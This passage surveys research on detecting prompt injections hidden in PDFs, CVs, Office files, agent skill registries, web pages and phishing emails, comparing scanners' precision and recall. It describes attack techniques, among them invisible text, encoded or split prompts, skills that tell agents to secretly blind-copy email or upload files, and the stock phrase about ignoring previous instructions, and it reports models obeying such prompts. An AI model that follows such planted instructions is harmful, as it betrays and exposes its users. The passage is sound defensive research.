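The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that PhantomLint can catch prompts with unfamiliar wording. Apart from 17 papers already known to contain hidden prompts, Murray found the real documents by searching Google for stock phrases, several of which are on PhantomLint's list or close to phrases on it. A CV whose hidden sentence praised the applicant in unfamiliar terms would probably not have turned up in the search, and step 1 of the tool might have missed it too. The test on ICML papers measures only false alarms, because nobody checked those papers by hand for prompts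 the tool had missed.

The comparison in step 3 also fails in some cases. It checks for missing words, so it would find no difference in the PDFs from Liu and Ming where extraction changes only the order of visible words.

PhantomLint is also slow. On a 2021 laptop it averaged 68.25 seconds for each ICML paper, or about two and a half days for the whole set, and 43.75 seconds for each of the 119 real documents. Murray calls this acceptable, which it may be for a conference that has weeks to check its submissions, but it would be too slow for a mail server that must scan each attachment before delivering it.

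Under ICML's rules, a correctly detected hidden prompt would not always have been evidence of misconduct. The organisers condemned hidden prompts that ask for a favourable review, but their statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, permits those meant to catch reviewers using LLMs.

### Detectors on real CVs

Zhang and colleagues had the advantage of real CVs that they hadn't found by searching for known phrases. They built two detectors, both of which the recruiting company hireEZ now uses in production. The first, which they used for their full search, combines rules with an LLM as judge. The rules check font size and colour, and also render each piece of text to measure whether it leaves any visible marks. The second detector gives the extracted text and images of the pages to a vision-language model, which can read both, and asks it which text is missing from the images.

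Both detectors produced results for 62,029 CVs. They both flagged 517 as manipulated, and the researchers confirmed all 100 that they checked by hand. Among CVs that only the rule-based detector flagged, 60 of 100 were manipulated. The false alarms included decorative lettering, headers and fragments of watermarks. Among those that only the vision model flagged, 41 of 85 were manipulated, and many of the false alarms were hallucinations that described plainly visible text as hidden. The researchers estimate an overall precision of 86.1% for the rule-based detector and 92.7% for the vision model.

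Recall is much less certain. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both detectors had passed, found no hidden text, and took this as a sign that misses are rare. But that result is still compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of the passed CVs, or roughly 1,800, which is more than twice as many as the two detectors correctly found.

The rule-based detector took 1.35 seconds per CV because its rules cleared about 98% of files without using an LLM. The vision model took 24.82 seconds per CV. For the full set of nearly 200,000 CVs, the rule-based detector costs about $20 and the vision model about $2,680, or 134 times as much.

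Zhang and colleagues also tried three existing detectors that read only the text. The test set had 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. Prompt Guard caught 5 of these. PromptArmor, which asks an LLM whether a text contains an injection, caught 7. DataSentinel, an LLM trained to be sensitive to injected instructions, caught 87, but its precision was 0.9%, slightly below the 1% expected from flagging CVs at random. It must have flagged more than 9,000 CVs.

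Prompt Guard and PromptArmor look for instructions, but most manipulated CVs contained only keywords, so perhaps ten of the 100 had an instruction. These figures therefore don't measure the share of hidden instructions that such tools catch. The test also favours the new detectors, because the 100 positive cases were ones that both had already flagged.

The keyword cases show that flattening a PDF into plain text can remove the only evidence of deception. An honest applicant and a dishonest one can list the same skills, one in black text and the other in white. Extraction discards the colour, and a better language model wouldn't help because nothing in the remaining words is wrong.

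### When ordinary files look suspicious

Liu and Ming's scanner, which checks only a file's structure, took under 0.3 seconds per academic PDF, while rendering the same pages and reading them with OCR took more than 20 seconds. The scanner also gave few hidden-text warnings on ordinary PDFs. The structure-only models in CrackedPDFs scored poorly, but one in three files in that test was a deliberate look-alike.

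Office files are closer to the benchmark's conditions. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined 2,229 real files from public collections, mostly from government sources, and found hidden text in 7% of the Word documents, a hidden sheet in 6% of the spreadsheets, and speaker notes in 71% of the presentations. The audience doesn't see speaker notes, but many extraction programs pass them on, so a rule that flagged all such content would stop most presentations.

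Li therefore recommends checking whether the text given to the model differs from what a person sees. His tool, Prism, mostly does this without drawing the page. It follows the file format's rules to work out what an Office program would display, so it removes white text on a white page but keeps it on a dark one. This takes about half a millisecond per document. Where the result depends on layout, Prism draws the document with two different programs, has a vision-language model read both pictures and reports any disagreement. This takes about 12 seconds.

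In one mode, Prism warns about mismatches. It flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents (2.6%), and several of those 5 had real mismatches, such as text beyond the edge of a slide. In the other mode, it replaces the usual extraction software and gives the model only the visible text. Li tried this with 28 crafted documents and three models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The documents misled the models in all 84 answers with ordinary extraction and in none with Prism's text.

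The crafted documents contained false or altered information and no commands, but withholding hidden text should work equally well against hidden commands. It also works without anyone having to decide whether a sentence is an attack. The drawback is that some hidden content is useful. For example, a manager who asks an assistant to summarise a presentation may well want the speaker notes included.

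### Messier files and attackers who adapt

A single synthetic page with selectable text is about the easiest document for a detector to check. The vision-model detector at hireEZ sometimes timed out on CVs of more than 20 pages, especially those with tables or several columns. Watermarks and template fragments caused many of the rule-based detector's false alarms, and the one-page documents in CrackedPDFs probably lack such leftovers because they were made by a generator. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also exclude scanned documents and say that their results don't establish performance on arbitrary real PDFs.

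None of these studies tested an attacker who repeatedly changes a file until the detector passes it, but their results suggest several places to start. An attacker who knows PhantomLint's ten phrases can ask for the same thing in different words. Knowing a rule-based detector's size and colour limits lets an attacker stay just outside them, although the check for visible ink might still catch the text. Li found that lettering half a point high got past Prism's fast check and a version of its slower check that read the text stored in a PDF. He hasn't yet tested lettering that small on the normal version of the slower check, which reads the page as a picture.

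Hiding less text can also work. Liu and Ming found that Kimi K2.6, a commercial AI service, mostly dropped hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line, which were enough to change a review code in the model's answer. Filters built into extraction programs to stop prompt injection cover only the hiding methods their designers thought of. OpenDataLoader, a program with such filters, removed near-invisible type and switched-off layers but passed on white, transparent and covered text.

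The researchers didn't run commercial antivirus engines on any of these documents. Li writes that malware scanners don't detect files like his. This is likely, given what scanners look for, but he didn't test it. The rule baseline in CrackedPDFs can't stand in for an antivirus product, because its rules were made for this one task. Unlike Prompt Guard in these tests, an antivirus engine receives the complete file, including its colours and coordinates. A check for invisible text could use them, but it would also flag honest senders' speaker notes and watermarks.

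## What antivirus engines and pattern rules report on instruction files for AI agents

The studies of detectors for PDFs and CVs left out commercial antivirus engines, but people run those engines every day on agent skills. A skill is built around a text file of instructions for an AI agent, usually called SKILL.md, and may also include scripts. When an agent judges that a skill would help with its current task, it loads the file into its prompt and follows the instructions. Instructions to an AI are out of place in a CV, but a skill consists mostly of them, so a scanner can't treat their presence as suspicious and has to determine whether following them would do harm.

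Much of the evidence comes from ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, where it can run commands, change files and use the network. Xiong and Zhang (2026) estimate in *After the Party* that the registry grew from 33,399 skills in March 2026 to 65,175 in June. ClawHub checks skills with antivirus engines, pattern rules and a semantic detector, so researchers can compare their results on the same files.

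### A clean file that leads to malware

The VirusTotal service scans a file with about seventy antivirus engines and reports their verdicts. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a ClawHub skill called "Yahoo Finance", which no engine flagged. The package contained almost no code. The instructions in its SKILL.md required Windows users to first download a ZIP file from a GitHub account, open it with a password and run the program inside. They directed Mac users to a script that downloaded a different program.

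Several engines did identify the Windows program as a trojan, and 16 flagged the Mac program, a variant of a known password stealer called Atomic Stealer. The engines were right each time, because the malware was in the programs and not in the text file. The text file was dangerous because it contained the instruction to fetch and run them. As VirusTotal put it, "The malware is the workflow." A single account had published 314 malicious skills, all following a similar pattern.

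To stop such skills, the registry needed a way to judge the instructions themselves. VirusTotal was promoting its own feature for this, Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model to summarise what a package would do.

ClawHub soon began checking every new skill with VirusTotal. It looks up the package's hash and uploads the package if VirusTotal has no analysis of it. ClawHub automatically approves a skill if Code Insight judges it benign, adds a warning if Code Insight judges it suspicious, and blocks the download if Code Insight judges it malicious. When OpenClaw announced the arrangement, it warned that a skill that uses natural language to tell an agent to do something malicious "won't trigger a virus signature".

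### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports scan results for 67,453 skills, nearly the whole registry on 31 May 2026. It compares VirusTotal with two other scanners. ClawHub's static analysis uses pattern rules for things like dangerous commands, exposed passwords and downloads from untrusted sources. SkillSpector, a semantic detector from NVIDIA, combines rules with an LLM that reads a skill's instructions and the abilities it declares. All the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, so they were partly studying their own tools.

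An LLM-based judge called ClawScan then gave each skill a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. The table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills that received each verdict.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static rules | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
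| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |
| All skills | 67,453 | 7.75% | 6.57% | 48.71% | 47.22% |

All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, or 0.69%. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner. Koc and colleagues also measured the overlap between pairs of scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged. For VirusTotal and the static rules this gives

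586 / (5,225 + 4,434 − 586) = 0.065

Two unrelated scanners with the same flag rates would both have flagged about 343 skills by chance. The actual count of 586 is higher, but still low. The highest overlap for any pair of scanners was 0.104.

The overlap of 0.094 between SkillSpector and VirusTotal understates how much they agree, because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and VirusTotal only 5,225. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the overlap would have been only 0.159. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so their results are weakly related.

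SkillSpector often flags a skill only because it could do damage. One skill copies a user's meeting notes to files on the same computer, using the login from an app the user already has. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, while ClawScan rated it clean because its behavior was disclosed. SkillSpector's warnings about data leaving the computer were slightly more common among clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996). Many legitimate skills, such as one that emails a summary to its user, are meant to send data somewhere.

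Of the suspicious skills, 77.2% had no flag from VirusTotal or the static rules. "Suspicious" here means that someone should review the skill before trusting it, so these nearly 20,000 skills were not necessarily attacks. One skill in this group came from a known OpenClaw maintainer and controlled a Roku television device. It was genuine, but it could also take commands through the messaging app Telegram without clear access control, and its description didn't properly disclose this.

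The static rules included a pattern for prompt injection, which matched 433 skills, or about 0.6%. Such a match can still leave the intent unclear. One skill contained the stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions and had a VirusTotal detection, yet ClawScan rated it suspicious, pending human review.

### Harm in code and harm in prose

The pattern reverses for the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them, and SkillSpector flagged only 14.

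Koc and colleagues attribute this to where the harm lies. If a skill includes a program that steals passwords, antivirus engines may recognise the file, but the text around it can be an ordinary description with little for SkillSpector to flag. If a skill instead tells the agent in plain English to do something risky, or asks for more access than it needs, SkillSpector can detect the problem, but there is no malware for the engines to find.

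Koc and colleagues only presume that bundled code or a skill's origin drove the malicious verdicts, and the figures could partly have other causes. Their explanation is plausible, though, and it fits what each tool inspects. OpenClaw also says that attackers tried to publish skills containing known malware as soon as ClawHub launched, and antivirus engines recognise known malware best.

The main problem is that ClawScan receives the results of all three scanners before it classifies a skill. ClawHub presents SkillSpector's findings as advice and doesn't block a skill because of them alone. If ClawScan likewise treats a VirusTotal detection as strong evidence of malice and a SkillSpector finding as a reason for caution, the malicious group will contain many VirusTotal detections regardless of the skills' content. The 72.8% is therefore not an independent measure of recall. ClawScan didn't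 simply copy VirusTotal, however. Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, ClawScan classified 1,847 as clean and only 150 as malicious.

The comparison is also less certain because Koc and colleagues count a scan that failed or never ran as "not flagged". Some of the 192 malicious skills without a SkillSpector flag may therefore be ones it never finished scanning. They also describe VirusTotal's results as the verdicts of antivirus engines, but ClawHub's arrangement with VirusTotal includes Code Insight, which uses an LLM. Some of the VirusTotal flags may have come from Code Insight, in which case the older engines flagged fewer skills than the table suggests.

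Even so, the registry would have lost many warnings by dropping either kind of tool. Without VirusTotal and the static rules, 142 of the malicious skills would have had no flag. Without SkillSpector, 56.3% of the suspicious skills would have had none. No scanner flagged another 50 malicious skills, which ClawScan classified using evidence such as their origin and the registry's moderation records. ClawScan can also classify a skill as malicious on policy grounds. One such skill openly offered to bypass CAPTCHAs and other bot detection, which would harm websites rather than the person who installed it.

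Human judgements provide a better check. Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. After discussing their disagreements, the two decided that 69 needed review. The three scanners' recall ranged from 21.67% to 61.06%.

A malware scanner could be expected to score low here, since the labellers also counted privacy and money concerns unrelated to malware. It is more worrying that even the best scanner missed nearly four in ten. The estimates are rough, though, because they describe a pool of only 276 skills, which the researchers chose because the files exactly matched an archived copy. Actual attacks also got past ClawHub's checks. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed the registry from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked.

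### Where attackers put the harmful part

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found malicious skills by running them. They collected 98,380 skills from two other registries in January 2026, and pattern rules and an LLM flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys as bait, and 762 showed behavior that warranted review. Two researchers reviewed each of those and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

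The malicious skills contained 632 vulnerabilities, the study's term for harmful elements such as a command that steals passwords. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md files, 8.5% were in scripts, and the rest were in configuration files and other sources. Liu and colleagues conclude that a scanner that examines only code will miss most of the problem.

Liu and colleagues found 532 vulnerabilities, 84% of the total, in SKILL.md, so that file is the right place to look. Many of them were probably commands rather than persuasive English, because an instruction file often contains commands for the agent or the user to run. The most common vulnerability in the study, with 159 cases, was downloading a script from the internet and running it. The study assigned 209 vulnerabilities to the categories that involve manipulating the agent through its instructions, hiding instructions or leaking its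 data. Even if all 209 were in SKILL.md, the other 323 found there were something else. A pattern rule can search a text file for a command just as it searches a script.

In some skills, the only harmful part was plain English instructions. One email skill contained instructions for the agent to blind-copy messages to the attacker's address without asking the user's permission or mentioning the copies. Sending email was the skill's normal job, and no program in the package did anything wrong. An antivirus engine has nothing to detect in such a skill. A semantic detector might catch it, because an honest developer has little reason to tell an agent to keep a secret from its user.

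In another case, an attacker copied a legitimate skill for making presentations and added three lines to a 484-line file. The new lines told the agent to run a backup script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. In SKILL.md alone, the instruction looked like a sensible precaution, so a detector would have needed to check the script as well.

Liu and colleagues found that attackers usually either downloaded and ran outside code or tried to override the agent's instructions, but not both. Attackers used only outside code in 110 skills, only instruction overrides in 16, and both in eight. The researchers recommend separate detectors and separate scores for the two kinds of attack, since a detector could do well overall while missing most of the 16.

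A simple signature could have caught the largest campaign, in which one publisher made 85 of the 157 skills. Each posed as a different brand, but all 85 shared 26 identical lines of text. A rule that searched for one of those lines would have caught them all, at least until the publisher reworded it. Because this publisher made more than half of the skills, the study's averages partly describe one attacker's habits.

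The true number of malicious skills is uncertain and may be far higher than 157. The researchers checked a sample of the suspicious skills that the test runs hadn't confirmed, and classed 93.2% of the sample as dormant malware, with triggers that didn't go off during the 60-second runs. If that is right, the total would be around 4,000. Nobody knows whether most of the harmful content in those skills is also in SKILL.md.

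General pattern rules did badly on the same registries. Liu and colleagues estimate that at most 1.1% of the alarms from Skill Scanner, a rule-based tool from Cisco, were correct. They traced many of the false alarms to ordinary technical writing, such as a login example that looked like a leaked password and a routine command for clearing temporary files that looked like an attempt to destroy data. Rules written for program code will tend to raise false alarms like these on instruction files, because good instructions contain examples.

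### Malicious code that no engine has seen

An antivirus engine may not detect harmful behaviour even when it is in code. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write malicious tools, which were Python functions that an agent can call. The tools covered 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as sending out private files, searching for passwords, deleting records and encrypting data. A separate program ran each tool to confirm that it did the harm, and rejected any tool whose structure was too similar to an earlier one. The researchers kept 100 tools for each behaviour, 1,300 in all. They also hid malicious functions inside thousands of real tools, which still did their advertised jobs.

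VirusTotal flagged none of the 1,300 stand-alone tools, even though a flag from a single engine would have counted. It flagged four of a sample of 1,300 of the altered real tools, and none of 1,147 collections of harmless tools. Its overall accuracy was 30.7%, and a program that never flagged anything would have scored 30.6%.

These are real misses, because the harm was in the code and the engines examine code. They probably missed it because nobody had seen this code before. Each working tool cost between one and three cents to produce with commercial models, so an attacker could easily afford new code for every victim. ClawHub's detection rate was much higher, probably in large part because attackers reused known malware.

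The test was also unusually hard for the engines. Tools that sent data out sent it to an address on the researchers' own machine, which has no bad reputation for an engine to look up. Some of the behaviours were mild, such as taking more than a minute to respond, or saving the tool's input to a local file, as many legitimate programs do for logging. Whether such code is malicious depends on what the user agreed to. The difficulty of the test does less to explain why the engines missed file encryption.

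Detectors built for agents did better but still missed many malicious tools. Tencent's scanner, which uses an LLM to examine a tool's code and description, missed about 59% of the stand-alone tools and wrongly flagged about 38% of the harmless collections. A similar scanner from Cisco caught at least 93% of the tools in each of the four groups whose tools contacted an outside address, but fewer than 10% in every other group. It raised almost no false alarms.

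### What a sandbox with an agent in it adds

In November 2026, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues tested several scanners and their own pipeline on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills (*The Devil Wears Markdown*). They used another 560 skills to set the scanners' thresholds and develop the pipeline.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor rules | 26 | 17 |
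| YARA rules | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, without an LLM | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a small LLM | 68 | 40 |
| New pipeline, given only the skill's content | 54 | 21 |
| New pipeline, with rule matches added | 28 | 3 |
| New pipeline, with sandbox evidence added | 63 | 5 |
| New pipeline, with both added | 68 | 5 |

The YARA rules had a recall of 0.91, but they also flagged 49 of the 60 harmless skills. Their F1 score of 0.72 was slightly lower than a program would get by flagging everything. Harmless skills triggered more alerts than malicious ones, averaging 106 compared with 60. The YARA rules were collections of general malware rules. Cisco's rules, which were written specifically for skills, had the same recall with 33 false positives. Adding a small LLM to Cisco's scanner lowered recall and increased false positives.

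The full pipeline had a recall of 0.85 with only five false positives. Most of the improvement came from a sandbox. Unlike the sandbox in the CV example, this one contained an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to use each skill for up to five minutes. The agent was instructed to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped and why. Other software logged the files, programs and network connections used during the run. A group of LLMs then assessed this evidence together with the rule matches and the skill's text.

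It isn't clear how much of the gain came from watching the skill run. The evidence included the agent's explanations of what it had refused to do. That agent was a capable commercial model, while the LLMs that made the final decision were open models from the Qwen family, so some of the gain may have come from having a more capable model read the instructions. The comparison with Cisco's scanner has the same weakness, since Cisco's LLM was far smaller than the one that gave the pipeline's verdicts.

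The effect of rule matches depended on whether the LLMs also had the sandbox evidence. When the researchers gave the LLMs only the skill's content and the rule matches, false positives fell from 21 to 3, but the number of malicious skills caught also fell, from 54 to 28. When the LLMs had the sandbox evidence too, the rule matches helped them catch five more malicious skills with no additional false positives. The test covered only 140 skills with one run each, so the difference of five could easily change in a repeat.

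In one of the five false positives, the LLMs' verdict contradicted their own findings. The skill looked up research papers and sent a password-like key to the service that needed it. Users installed it by running a script from the supplier's website. The pipeline reported that the installation command was harmless and that the sandbox had found no sign of malware, but it still gave the skill a score of 92 and classified it as malware. Some of the other false positives might be real detections, because many of the skills labeled harmless came from a curated public list and the researchers hadn't checked them for malware.

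Five false positives out of 60 would still be a high rate for a public registry. Liu and colleagues confirmed about one skill in 630 as malicious. At that rate, a registry of 100,000 skills would contain about 160 malicious ones. The pipeline would catch 136 of them but also flag about 8,300 harmless skills, so only about one alarm in 60 would be correct. Cisco's scanner without an LLM would catch 146 but flag nearly 55,000 harmless skills, or one correct alarm in nearly 380. A larger share of the alarms would be correct if many of the dormant skills are also malicious.

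The pipeline also takes a lot of time and computing power. The final stage alone typically took nearly two minutes per skill on a cluster of eight high-end graphics processors, not counting the sandbox run. ClawHub processes thousands of new and updated skills a day. A registry could sandbox only the skills that less demanding scanners flag, but then it would never run the skills that all of those scanners had passed.

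## What scans of the web and of email find

Web pages and emails are written mostly for people, so an order to an AI stands out more there than in a registry of skills. Several teams have searched them for stock phrases on a very large scale. Their results give a rough idea of how common hidden prompts are outside the laboratory and how often a pattern rule's matches are correct.

### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

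In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest published search. They searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They collected phrases from earlier research, news reports and demonstrations, then swapped in synonyms to produce a list of 3,963. For example, "ignore previous instructions" also produced versions with "commands" or "forget". They considered machine-learning detectors but judged that these would take too much computation for a billion pages, so they used an algorithm that looks for all the phrases in a single pass through each page. The search is therefore a very large pattern rule.

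It produced 27,860 matches. Khodayari and colleagues then checked what each phrase was doing on its page, sorting matches into groups where the same text appeared in the same setting and inspecting the unresolved ones individually. A match counted only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI. Tutorials and news articles that merely quoted the phrase did not count. In the end 12,075 matches were real, on 9,676 pages:

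precision = 12,075 / 27,860 = 0.43

affected pages = 9,676 / 1,200 million ≈ 8 per million

The precision figure overstates how well the rule works on page content. Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in an HTTP header as real without checking its context. A header is a line of technical information that a server sends ahead of the page, and people don't put tutorials there. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 matches counted as real were in headers. Without them, the precision is (12,075 − 5,408) / (27,860 − 5,408), or about 0.30, so roughly seven in ten matches in the pages themselves were false alarms.

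The search nevertheless wrongly flagged only 10,674 pages, or about 9 in every million. PhantomLint, the tool that compares a document's text with its appearance, wrongly flagged 0.092% of conference papers, or 920 in every million. If it had the same error rate on web pages, where real prompts are so rare, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be correct, even if it found every real prompt.

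The rate also varied widely around the average of eight pages per million. The 9,676 pages came from only 285 hosts, and the 10,000 most popular sites had lower rates than obscure ones. The exceptions included job listings, web hosting and shopping, where even some popular sites had raised rates.

### Who writes these prompts

To make the collection more varied, the team also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected servers. This added 3,312 prompts, which can't be used to estimate how common such prompts are because the team retrieved only material that matched a phrase. The full collection has 15,387 prompts on 2,042 hosts. The table shows what they were for. The counts overlap because some prompts had more than one aim.

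| Aim | Typical request to the AI | Prompts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Return random numbers, or repeat a word endlessly | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | Don't reuse this page or train on it | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing bots | Include a given phrase in the reply | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task and do something else | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation | Praise a product, cite this page or favour a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
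| Data theft | Reveal secret keys or the system's own instructions | 13 | 10 |

In Common Crawl, about 81% of the prompts came from the operator of the site they appeared on. Most of these operators seem to be annoyed by programs that copy their pages. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but a blogger who tells scrapers to return random numbers would probably call it self-defence. Only 48 prompts promoted a job candidate. Some employers have used the same technique against applicants, putting instructions in job adverts that tell any AI writing an application to begin by saying that it is a bot.

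The 43% precision figure is the share of matches that really were instructions to an AI, including harmless ones such as copyright notices addressed to chatbots. A smaller share of the alarms would be useful to someone who only wants to block attacks.

About 70% of the prompts were in places that a browser never displays. Khodayari and colleagues describe these places as non-rendered HTML, but headers, which are outside the page itself, held 7,887 prompts, just over half of the total. Comments, metadata and data written for search engines held another 2,892, or 19%. A program that passes only a page's text to a model leaves out the headers, so many of these prompts probably never reach the model.

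The other 4,608 prompts were in ordinary parts of the page. When the team opened those pages in a browser in January 2026, some prompts had gone and some pages wouldn't load, which left 2,939 prompts to check. Of these, 2,703 (92%) counted as hidden. That figure may be slightly too high, because the colour test counted text as hidden if its contrast was below the level that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text, and people can often read somewhat fainter text.

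### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues next picked 100 different prompts at random and ran 5,200 trials, asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained the prompts. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the server's raw response with its headers, and a structured outline of the page as a browser would show it.

With plain text, the models followed the prompt instead of the task 3.9% of the time, and the three smallest models did so 8% of the time. The rate was 1.1% with HTML or the outline and 0.2% with the raw response.

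Errors account for part of that drop. HTML and raw responses were too long for some models, so 20.3% of the HTML trials and 25.8% of the raw ones ended in an error. But leaving out the errors raises the HTML rate to only about 1.4%, so the structure does seem to help models resist the prompt. Khodayari and colleagues think this is because the markup shows the model that a sentence was in a comment or a hidden element, while plain text makes it look like any other sentence.

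The plain-text figure could also be too low. Reducing a page to its text removes headers and comments, so a model never received any prompt stored in them. The rate for prompts that reached the model would then be higher than 3.9%.

The two commercial models in the test, one of which was GPT-5.4, obeyed the injection in 5 of 800 trials and pointed it out in about a quarter of the 800. In six trials across the whole test, a model identified the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

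These low rates are for prompts found on the web, many of which are jokes or protests that nobody tested on a model. Attackers who test and revise their prompts can achieve far higher rates, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments showed.

### What 54 templates can and can't show

Many of the prompts differed by only a word or two. Khodayari and colleagues grouped similar ones into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of the prompts. The most common template, which tells an AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, accounted for 3,504 prompts. The prompts also stayed in place for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a prompt in that copy.

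A few dozen pattern rules would apparently catch nearly everything here and keep working for months, whereas malware signatures go out of date when attackers change their code. Khodayari and colleagues recommend that defenders target these templates first.

The researchers found the prompts by searching for known phrases. A prompt that was worded differently, or was in another language, in code or in a picture, never entered the collection, so it couldn't lower the 95% figure. The search also affected their finding that 99% of the prompts openly tried to replace the model's task, since most of the phrases were about doing that. They say their count is a lower bound and that nobody knows how many prompts it missed.

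Some of the repetition also comes from single websites. Five of the ten most common templates appeared on only one or two hosts, including one found on 1,463 pages across two hosts. A rule for that template would catch many prompts but affect very few people.

The study gives a decent estimate of precision but none of recall. To measure recall, researchers would have to search for prompts without relying on their wording, as Zhang and colleagues did when they searched CVs for hidden text. On the web, that method would raise far more false alarms, because ordinary pages contain many menus and labels that the browser hides until someone needs them.

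Checking for both a known phrase and hidden text might work better. Tutorials usually display the phrases they discuss, so a rule that fires only when the phrase is also hidden should raise fewer false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues suggest invisibility as a signal but haven't tested it as a detector. The combined rule would still miss prompts that avoid the known phrases, and anyone whose prompt gets blocked can reword it, since the number of possible wordings has no practical limit. At present, few people who write these prompts have had a reason to reword them.

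### Google's three filters

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published in April, describes a search of the same archive, which adds two to three billion pages a month. Google's first attempts had the same problem with false alarms. Most of the matches were research papers, educational blog posts and security articles that quoted prompt injections in order to discuss them.

Google therefore filtered the pages in three stages. Pattern rules picked out pages with popular phrases, such as those that address the reader as an AI. Google's Gemini model then classified the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it fit the rest of the document. Finally, people reviewed what was left. Running the pattern rules first saves computation, because Gemini processes only a tiny part of the web. Gemini can also filter out the tutorials, which a phrase search can't recognise. But the later stages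 can only improve precision, because Gemini never processes a page that doesn't contain one of the phrases.

Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some authors wanted a visiting AI to change its tone, and others asked it to add useful context to its summary. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors, in a few cases with elaborate text apparently written by automated marketing software. One site tried to send visiting AIs to a page that never stops loading.

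Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the files on a user's computer. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed. The data theft example it published was a website author's experiment. Researchers described much better ways to steal data in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them.

The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The comparison used the same method at both dates, so a real increase is likely, though only among prompts with familiar wording. The archive also leaves out most social media.

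### A page with 24 attempts

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes a scam ad for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the ad, and the attacker had labelled the attempts in the code. Some hid the instruction in invisible text or placed it far off the screen. Others encoded it, split it across several parts of the page, repeated it in other languages or assembled it only after the page had loaded.

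Unit 42 argues that this variety helps the attacker, since only one version has to get past the security tools. That is true if the tools remove each prompt they recognise and let the rest of the page through. If they reject the whole page, the variety hurts the attacker, because recognising one crude version is enough to block them all. A search like Khodayari and colleagues' would miss the encoded versions but could still flag such a page for its plainest one.

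Other pages in the article tried to promote a site impersonating a betting company, get an agent to delete a database, or sign a user up for a paid plan. Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for building such prompts. It says attackers are "actively" using the prompts as weapons, but it knows of no confirmed case in which a prompt fooled a working ad-review system. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that detect these attacks.

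Unit 42's article is also a good test for a detector, because it includes a note near the top instructing AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. A scanner that flags any instruction addressed to an AI would flag this note.

### Phishing emails written for filters

There is no public archive of email to search, so most of what is known about malicious prompts in email comes from companies that sell email security. Each company sees only its own customers' mail and chooses which cases to publish, and it has more reason to publish a message its product caught than one it missed. These reports are good evidence that such messages exist, but they don't reliably show how common or effective the messages are.

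SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early case from September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice analyzed by the company StrongestLayer. The email contained a large block of text hidden from the recipient. Part of it was irrelevant comments in several languages, probably meant to confuse scanners, and part was a ready-made assessment for an LLM that described the message as a routine, low-risk business notice. The attached file exploited Follina, a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, to download and run another program. That program also contained a prompt for AI scanners.

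StrongestLayer's analysts worked out the attack from the attachment. SC Media doesn't name any scanner that the prompt fooled. An older tool has one advantage over an AI-based one here, because the email's description of itself doesn't affect whether a signature for the Follina exploit matches the attachment.

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security described two phishing emails with a different kind of hidden text. One was a fake cloud storage warning that contained the small print from a real Adidas newsletter in size-zero type. The other posed as a health insurance notice and contained a passage from an online romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The attackers apparently hoped that an AI filter would weigh the scam together with the padding and classify the whole email as harmless.

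Sublime caught both. Most of the signs it lists for the first are old ones, such as a suspicious link, urgent wording, an impersonated brand and a sender who had never written before. Wescott had seen a few dozen different examples in one week, but he told IT Brew, "We did not see it work."

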